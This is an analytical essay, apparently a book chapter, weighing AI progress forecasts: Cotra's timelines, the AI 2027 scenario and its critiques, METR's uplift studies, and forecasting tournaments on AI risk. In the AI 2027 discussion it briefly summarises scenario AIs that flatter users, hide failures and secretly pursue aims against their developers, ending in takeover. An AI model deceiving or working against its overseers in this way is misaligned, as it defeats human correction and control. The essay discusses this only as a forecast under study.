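The claim about time to prepare depended on the date. In 2020, a median forecast of 2053 left 33 years, while a forecast of 2030 would have left ten, of which more than six have passed. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, someone with inside knowledge agrees that Open Philanthropy's view around 2020 was roughly a 30-year median and a 10% chance of "utter AI ruin", but warns that this leaves out a lot of detail. Anyone who chose 10% because 30 years seemed long enough to solve alignment should now have a higher estimate, but that reason doesn't apply to someone who based the 10%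 only on the difficulty of the problem.

In 2022, Cotra found that making her median forecast more than ten years earlier changed little in practice. In theory, Open Philanthropy should have given a larger share of its money to AI relative to causes such as preventing pandemics, but it already wanted to spend more on AI than it could find and assess good projects for. She expected the largest effect to be that she and others would press people more urgently to work on the problem.

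Faster algorithmic progress also strengthens the case for a fast takeoff. New chip factories take years to build, but an AI that finds better methods could run them on existing chips. In Crox's version of Davidson's model, algorithmic efficiency improves by six or seven orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues make this less likely. If the largest gains appear only in larger training runs, AI researchers would soon need more chips to benefit from their own discoveries, or even to notice them. The speed of a takeoff therefore depends much more than Cotra's date on what the threefold figure measures.

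The miss causes the most trouble for plans to control AI by limiting chips. Suppose governments forbid any training run above 10²⁶ operations, which the largest runs have probably passed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At Cotra's rate, a system that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today would still need 2.7 × 10²⁵ in five years, so governments could keep up by lowering the limit modestly. If the requirement instead fell threefold a year, the system would need only 4 × 10²³ operations, little more than GPT-3 needed in 2020. *The Closing Window* warns that governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and that such control would fail altogether if one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

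But limits on chips might also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines those limits. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at very small scales, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over a decade, less than hardware did. If so, a small group with a few chips would fall behind the large developers instead of catching up. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the leading models improved mainly because their developers used about 5,000 times more computing power, while improvements shared across the industry contributed a factor of only 7.5.

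The same study finds that developers' private techniques matter most for fitting existing abilities into smaller and cheaper models. Limits on chips are therefore likely to be better at delaying a new ability than at containing one a large developer has already built. Governments would have to impose these limits before a dangerous system exists, and if Crox's dates are right, they have much less time than Cotra's forecast suggested.

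## AI 2027: a forecast graded part by part

Other people could correct Cotra's forecast because they could measure some of its inputs. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with many more measurable parts. It gives dated predictions for company revenues, test scores, computing power and the speed of AI research, so they could grade it in parts long before its final date. Progress fell behind the scenario in the first year. In November 2026, however, new measurements suggested that AI was speeding up AI research sooner than in the scenario, and this is the part of the forecast that matters most for danger.

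### The model behind the date

The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which builds AI that is especially good at AI research and uses each model to develop the next one faster. Early in 2027 AI takes over all of OpenBrain's programming, and by the end of the year the company has a superintelligence. In one ending the AI kills everyone, and in the other people keep control of it, but a small group of technology executives and government officials holds most of the power. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the launch that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, but that his median was 2028 and the other authors' medians were later.

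Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were the main forecasters behind the date. They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", which could do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The simpler of their two methods had four steps:

1. Start from METR's time horizon for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, which was 15 minutes in early 2025.
2. Judge how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years of work and Jurkovic a month and a half.
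3. Extend the trend until it reaches that horizon, and add a few months for the system to become cheap.
4. Shorten the wait, because AI would speed up the research along the way.

The fourth step depends on uplift, or how much faster people or organisations work with AI than without it. AI 2027 favoured a second method. This method started from the date when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, and added time for abilities those tasks leave out.

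In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, took the forecast apart. The main target was the third step. Both forecasters gave about 40% of the weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months,

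which is always less than 45. The horizon therefore becomes infinite within 45 months, however short it is at the start and however long a horizon the job requires. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the likeliest date for a superhuman coder still came out in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. As titotal allowed, such a curve could be a reasonable approximation for a few years. But the authors had given little reason to choose it, and METR's 11 data points could not settle the matter. titotal fitted two curves to them about equally well, one of which reached infinity by 2030 and the other only a few months.

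The fourth step was also flawed. Its formula put the speed of research at about 1.1 times a baseline in early 2025 and raised it as AI improved. When titotal ran the formula backwards, it gave about 0.6 times the baseline for 2022. This implied a much larger gain since 2022 than Jurkovic's estimate, which was that AI tools had so far made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster.

titotal also found that the second method did not use its own curve of RE-Bench scores, because the forecasters had entered the date by hand. And a graph that the authors had shared as the scenario's path for time horizons had not come from the model at all.

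Lifland conceded several of these points. He agreed to drop one argument for the accelerating curve, and to explain that the RE-Bench curve had only informed the forecasters' judgement and that the graph did not represent the model. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes with a model are better than vibes alone. This fairly defends building a rough model, but it doesn't excuse showing readers a graph that no model had produced. The model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland himself had forecast 2030, partly because he expected the model to contain mistakes that nobody had found yet.

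### Grading the first year

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's |
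| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Coding time horizon | Rising towards a superhuman coder in March 2027 | 1.04 or 0.66 times the pace, depending on the curve |
| Uplift in AI software research | Rising through 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the scenario had started |
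| Leading company's head start | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The time-horizon forecast has two grades because titotal had criticised the original graph. Real progress was slightly ahead of a typical run of the forecasting model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but a third slower than the mistaken graph showed. Without the criticism, the forecasters might have graded themselves only against that graph, which their own assumptions did not support.

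The overall figure of 65% also depends on the authors' choice to average within categories, such as revenue and computing power, and then across them. Taken individually, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them are about computing power. The authors had good reason not to let one input dominate, since most of their uncertainty was about how much ability a given amount of computing power produces.

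At 65% of the pace, everything takes about one and a half times as long. The scenario's takeoff runs from the start to the end of 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 and last about 18 months instead of 12. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, which moved their adjusted range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

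The parts of the scenario were moving at very different speeds, but this calculation applies one speed to all of them. A takeoff depends far more on uplift than on company valuations. In February 2026, uplift alone would have been a better guide to the takeoff, and it was well behind the scenario's schedule.

### Does AI make people faster?

The best evidence on uplift in 2025 came from a trial by METR. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools on. With AI, they took 19% longer. They had expected to be 24% faster, and after finishing they still thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

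The trial tested early-2025 tools on programmers who knew their code so well that an assistant had little to add, so it doesn't show what later tools did for other people. Its more lasting result is that programmers can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, a reason to distrust every survey that asks them.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Kokotajlo and his colleagues cite its results as a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. But METR (2026) judged the data unreliable, because programmers increasingly refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. Those who expected to gain most from AI were therefore likely to be missing, which would make the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who volunteered. As AI becomes more useful, the results of such trials will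 matter more, but the trials will be harder to run because fewer people will agree to work without AI.

Researchers have since had to rely on weaker evidence. In a May 2026 METR survey, respondents put the gain in the value of their work at a median of 1.4 to 2 times, and the gain in speed at three times. They estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. METR had some doubts about the size of these estimates, and working three times as fast on less important tasks does not produce three times the value.

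Another method estimates the uplift from how much code a company produces. In July 2026 METR worked out what an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic would imply. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work contribute to research in those proportions, the uplift is 8 to the power of one half, or about 2.8. If AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code, the figure is between 2.3 and 2.7. But AI often writes more code than a person would for the same purpose, and some of the extra code is barely useful. If the real increase was fourfold, the uplift falls to 2.

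### Dates that moved out and back

Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their forecasts several times as this evidence came in. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their medians up to January 2026, and later updates give the more recent ones. They forecast three milestones. An automated coder is an AI for which a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same test for the whole research staff. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual work.

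| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2031 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder in late 2029, AGI in December 2030 | Automated coder in early 2032, AGI in January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Automated coder in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder in November 2027 | Automated coder in January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

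Lifland moved his AGI date to 2033 in July 2025, citing corrections to the model and evidence that AI slowed programmers down. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. The next month the AI Futures Project replaced the model that titotal had criticised. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, in significant part because the group now expected less uplift from AI before that point.

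Several newspapers reported these changes as an expert postponing the end of humanity. They compared the scenario's most likely year, 2027, with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by two to three years. His earlier revisions were much larger. Between 2018 and the end of 2020, his median moved from about 2070 to 2030.

The dates then moved earlier again, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why. METR had improved its measurements, and new models were keeping up with the faster trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one.

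By August the group distrusted time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon would correspond to an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used coding uplift instead. Let u be the present uplift, U the uplift at which the milestone arrives, and d the time in which u − 1 doubles. The wait is then

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo guessed that u was 2, U was 20 and the doubling time d was five months. Those values give 4.2 doublings, which take 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. The date depends heavily on u and d, which nobody had measured well. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff had put their own uplift, u, at 4. With that value and the same doubling time, the automated coder would arrive after 13 months, in September 2027.

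The forecasters were somewhat encouraged that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but weaker than agreement between three independent measurements, because the same people chose the uncertain numbers in all three calculations. They admitted that they might have been unconsciously biased.

In the same update they raised their grade for the scenario's pace to 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% as a central figure. At that pace the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The grade rose partly because they dropped their old predictions for mid-2025 test scores, where the scenario had been much too optimistic, and some old ones about computing power. Uplift was still far behind the other measures.

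### METR's visit to Anthropic

The largest change came in November. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's computing power, staffing and test results, including results for unreleased models, and had interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not surprise them. They ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

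The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. By this measure, progress since October 2025 has run at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment of that evidence.

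If a company's models improve twice as fast as before, its researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the visit, explained why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from both computing power and better methods. If each normally contributes half, and computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour.

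Cotra's range was four to nine times. She raised the estimate to about ten for the present, since researchers who work faster also use up the easy discoveries faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12. The similarity of the two figures is only limited support for her estimate, because METR's trial had shown that people judge such uplift badly, and because uncertainty compounds with each step of the calculation.

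Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, and that this put reality five months ahead of the scenario. METR's figures give about the same speed-up, since 80% of an acceleration of 0.9 is 0.72. The scenario's figure for the end of 2026, a speed-up of 1.9, is higher but covers only software research. If methods and computing power normally contribute equally, a speed-up of 1.7 in overall progress requires software research to go about 2.4 times as fast.

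The authors had published their previous forecasts less than three months earlier. Their model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive of the three sets. They now forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

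They considered whether the model had failed because of wrong parameter values or faults in its structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. They did infer that each additional point on the capabilities index had recently been adding more uplift than earlier points had. The most likely source of the error is therefore their assumption about how much a given level of AI capability helps researchers, which they had revised down in December 2025. This diagnosis does fairly well on two of the four tests for dividing blame, because the assumption was in the model beforehand and correcting it leads to new dates. It does worse on independent measurement, because they inferred the uplift from how fast AI models improved.

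The size of the surprise is also a reason to be cautious about the new dates. Suppose a reader had thought the model 70% likely to be well calibrated, and suppose a badly calibrated model would produce a surprise this large one time in five. The reader should now lower that 70% to 32%. Yet one of the new forecasts comes from the same model. The authors kept only the runs in which the speed-up reached 1.7 by November 2026, and these gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Such runs were rare a few months earlier, so they may be unusual in other ways too. Simple extrapolations, which don't have this problem, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

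### Doubts about the doubling

Sceptics mostly accept that Anthropic's models have been improving faster, but dispute the cause. The blogger Nostalgebraist, who had spotted the weak number in Cotra's 2020 forecast, pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed. That happened in the middle or second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to think at length before they answer. Nobody attributed that speedup to AI assistants, which were not good enough then. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount a year later. If AI assistants caused the second speedup, one might expect the industry's leading models to have sped up twice, but each company sped up once. Anthropic may just have benefited from the new training method later.

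Epoch AI partly supports this. It found that progress sped up on three of four measures of ability, apparently because of reasoning models, and that two straight lines with a break between them fitted best. METR's report also agrees with Nostalgebraist about late 2025, when other causes mattered more. They disagree about 2026, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for its 80% figure.

Another reader, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*. The points fitted quite well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced the larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. On that reading, progress still accelerated, but by less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a jump with no change of speed afterwards is defensible for the publicly available models alone, but not once the unreleased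 ones are added. He thought nobody should have been surprised, because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 for models from all companies. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look too fast, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. If the true figure is 1.4 and AI causes 80% of the acceleration, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3, which would have surprised few people.

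Further measurements should help decide between these explanations. A new training method speeds up progress once, and progress then continues at the new rate. If AI is doing more and more of the research, progress should keep getting faster through 2027, unless the difficulty of making discoveries rises just as fast. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz, who takes the report very seriously, still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

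### Which errors bear on danger

Uplift is a shared assumption, like the claim about AI research in the earlier office-work example. It affects the date of the scenario's takeoff, because AI that speeds up research brings every later milestone closer. It also affects the takeoff's speed, because the passage to superintelligence takes one year in the scenario only if AI does most of the research. So when uplift was behind the scenario in February 2026, readers had reason to expect a later and slower takeoff, and to worry somewhat less about a sudden one. The November report is a reason to shift those expectations back toward an earlier and faster takeoff. A critic who cited METR's 2025 trial against a fast takeoff should also give some weight to METR's later evidence, allowing for its redactions.

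The same error need not change the date and the speed by the same amount. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, made a large change to his expected date and a moderate one to the chance that AI progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. He divides the feedback loop into three stages:

- More capable AI does more research work. The report made this look much stronger than he had thought.
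- More research work adds up to more research, even without more computing power for experiments. Progress has already roughly doubled without hitting this limit, which refutes the most pessimistic economists, but the limit could still appear later.
- More research leads to more capable AI. This looks slightly stronger.

Davidson points out that a reader who accepts the acceleration but doubts that AI caused it can't leave all three stages unchanged. If AI gave researchers little extra help, ordinary research must have produced more progress than expected, which strengthens the third stage. But on Nostalgebraist's account, the extra progress came from one new method, and there may not be another as good.

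AI 2027 put OpenBrain 3–9 months ahead of its rivals, but the leading American companies were at most about two months apart. As in the dispute over GPT-5, a close race makes a single dominant developer less likely but strengthens the fear that rivals will cut corners. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into one national effort. It had not done so by August 2026, which slightly weakens the fear of an all-out race between the American and Chinese governments.

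Other errors have almost no bearing on danger. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion four months later than in the scenario, but that delay is not evidence about whether people can control a superintelligence. Neither is revenue, except as a rough sign of how useful the models are. These predictions are still worth grading because they show whether the forecasters understand the industry, but a good score on them is not a reason to be more afraid of AI.

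The scenario's most alarming claims are about misalignment, and none of these measurements tests them, because an uplift of ten is compatible with either an obedient AI or a treacherous one. In the scenario's early part, models flatter their users and sometimes hide their failures, and developers can't tell whether a model is honest or has learned to look honest. The grading of this part covers only the prediction that incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024 would not recur in public use. It includes a possible counterexample from 2025, when the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The scenario's disaster requires much more than flattery and hidden failures, because a later AI has to acquire aims that conflict with its developers' and pursue them in secret while they rely on it to build its successor. Evidence for or against that has to come from experiments on models' aims and from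 incidents such as the July attack on Hugging Face.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, although it thought they might already have passed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, its arrival in 2027 instead of 2030 would remove three years in which somebody might have found a way to align it. The earlier date would do much less harm if companies are in fact on track.

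### Dates missed on purpose

AI Futures Project's recent dates are all based on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The group admitted in August 2026 that its published notes had implied an allowance for such slowdowns, while some of its forecasters had been assuming there would be none. Its forecasts since then describe what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments halted large training runs for two years and no superhuman AI researcher appeared in 2027, the miss would not count against the forecast.

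This is a reasonable condition, and the authors stated it before the dates in question, but it could become an excuse if they blamed a small delay for a large miss. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic would wait at least six weeks before beginning the main training of its next model, though smaller-scale research would continue. In December forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, that this would delay the arrival of dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, Anthropic's decision will therefore explain almost none of the miss.

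A long pause, by contrast, would weaken the claim that competition always drives developers forward, and it would give researchers time to work on alignment. Kokotajlo and his co-authors published their November forecast partly to argue for such a pause, so they would be glad to miss their date because developers paused.

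## Forecasting tournaments: does accuracy on AI progress go with any view of the danger?

The forecasts examined so far mostly came from one person or a small group, and no single record can show whether people who misjudge the speed of AI progress also tend to misjudge its danger. Hinton overestimated AI in radiology and Cotra underestimated AI in general, yet both take the danger seriously. To find a pattern, researchers need many people who answer the same questions about progress and danger, and enough time to learn who was right about progress. Forecasting tournaments come closest to providing both.

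### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are people who have predicted events unusually well, mostly in politics and economics, up to about two years ahead. The experts studied AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons and similar subjects at universities, laboratories and think tanks.

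*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put them in online groups, at first with participants of the same type, to discuss 59 questions, many with several parts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the process. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They couldn't do the same for extinction by 2100, so for distant dates they rewarded participants for writing persuasive explanations and correctly predicting other participants' answers.

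The median estimates for the whole century, most of them from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, were far apart.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause, killing at least 10% of people | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction from AI (AI experts only) | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups differed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Months of argument, with money for persuading others, changed very few minds.

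Neither group quite matched its name. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that takes AI danger very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts who signed up dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. Some participants later complained that the organisers had counted people without the required track record as superforecasters, and that many answers were careless. One recalled people who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

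Some participants had already drawn a lesson from AI's earlier failures to arrive on schedule, which their teams noted in written summaries. One summary included the argument that Yudkowsky's views deserved little weight because he had a history of wrong predictions. A superforecaster who disagreed wrote afterwards that many of the others took recent progress for the same kind of hype that had ended in disappointment before.

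### Who was surprised by AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Institute published the scores that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on four tests of AI.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
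|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every test. The four results aren't independent, because all of them depended on whether language models would improve quickly after 2022, and anyone who doubted that would have been wrong on all four. If they amount to a single surprise, they favour the experts' forecasts by a factor of only two to four. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would give a factor of about 65, but that would require the results to be independent.

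*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews contests that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. In those contests too, professional superforecasters underestimated progress on AI tests by the widest margins. After a year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to climate technology. They expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air by more than the superforecasters did. Specialists expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, but this made them more accurate only on AI.

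Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individuals did no better than two simple methods, predicting no change and extending current trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending current trends.

### Accuracy and worry

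The Institute also compared participants' accuracy so far with their estimates of long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

A modest link could still exist. With 169 people, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true one of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Luck also affects scores on 38 questions, which hides part of any link between skill and worry. If skill explained only a quarter of the differences in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would show up as 0.15. The questions also covered bioweapons and hydrogen, so the scores only partly measured understanding of AI.

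A more basic problem with using near-term questions to settle the dispute is that, as *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes, participants agreed much more about what AI would do in the next few years than about its dangers. If a worried person and a sceptic both give AI a 5% chance of winning an olympiad gold medal, they get the same score whatever happens. The tournament could have found a link between accuracy and views of the danger only if people with different views had expected different progress by 2025.

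The people most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, suggests this may be because people look for evidence that confirms their views and are less careful when their forecasts won't be checked in time to embarrass them. But someone who sincerely thinks that AI will become dangerous in the 2040s would show the same pattern, because they have no reason to forecast anything unusual for 2024.

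Participants who were best at predicting the others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every cause. The organisers hope this ability is an early sign of accuracy about the distant future. So far it is doubtful evidence of such accuracy, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another.

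The superforecasters' answers to a later survey give a rough idea of how much their error about AI progress should change their view of the danger. The 78 who replied had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. When the organisers asked them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%. AI experts, of whom only about 20 replied, went from 2% to 6%. The second question didn't specify that AI had to be the cause, so the assumption may have mattered less than these figures suggest. On these answers, a superforecaster who was now certain of AGI by 2070 would have reason to raise the estimate to about 1%, still a sixth of the experts' figure. Both groups were assuming the same timeline, so most of their disagreement is about what happens once AGI exists.

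The Forecasting Research Institute has since looked for better questions. It brought together 22 people in two groups, one that put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and one that put it at 0.12%, and had them search for events before 2030 that would do most to change their minds. The original tournament's next results are also due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does say so, it will be a much worse miss for the superforecasters than the olympiad was, but again mainly a miss about timing.

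### People who expected AGI soon

Many people in the tournament doubted that AI would matter much in the near future, but most of those in a later survey did not. The AI Digest, a website about AI, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with what happened.

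| At the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
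| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasts of test scores were good compared with those in the earlier tournament. The respondents had some help, because OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time of the survey, and o3 had already raised the best FrontierMath score to 24%. They did worse on questions that weren't about test scores, where they underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. The revenue figure they started from was several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only a small part of the revenue error.

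Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 also tended to predict higher test scores. They were about as accurate as those who expected such machines later, whose slight lead could easily be chance. This makes sense because people can expect them late for different reasons. Some think test scores will rise slowly, while others expect scores to soar but think high scores are weak evidence that AI can do real work. A year of test results can prove the first group wrong but is little evidence against the second group's view.

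The survey also included a few questions directly about danger. OpenAI rates its own models for several kinds of risk, and the respondents forecast whether those ratings would rise. They thought it likely that the ratings for cyberattacks and for acting autonomously would go from low to medium, and both did. But they gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats would reach "high", and it did. Despite how worried they were about extinction, they had underestimated this more immediate danger. Many hadn't expected AI to give useful help with such weapons to people with only basic training.

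Too few of the 421 forecasters were unworried for the scores to show whether worried people forecast better than sceptics. But the scores do show that people who fear AI can predict its near-term progress fairly soberly. Ajeya Cotra came third, although in 2020 she had forecast slower progress than occurred, and she underestimated AI again in January 2026, soon after the tournament.

### Eighteen months of expecting too little

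In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored forecasts from a wider range of people. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most over the previous 18 months, that AI researchers had done somewhat better, and that company leaders had done best. Someone who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median date for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of these problems. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

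Todd traces his errors to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one in case the speed-up didn't last. He had also misread low scores. When scores grow by multiplication, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a test with very low scores may be only a few doublings from being solved.

People underestimated revenue too. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. So someone could misjudge what AI would be able to do and still be right about how much it would change the economy.

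Todd's ranking deserves some caution. Company leaders mostly make loose public remarks, which are easier to grade generously than probabilities. They also see their own models months before anyone else, which helps them greatly in predicting the next year. Most importantly, AI progress sped up during these 18 months, and in such a period the most optimistic people will look like the best forecasters. In the 1960s the same test would have put Simon near the bottom and the sceptics at the top. Todd didn't compare anyone's accuracy with their estimate of the danger. If he had, the people most optimistic about progress would have gained credit for their views on danger because AI happened to speed up.

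### Does the skill carry over?

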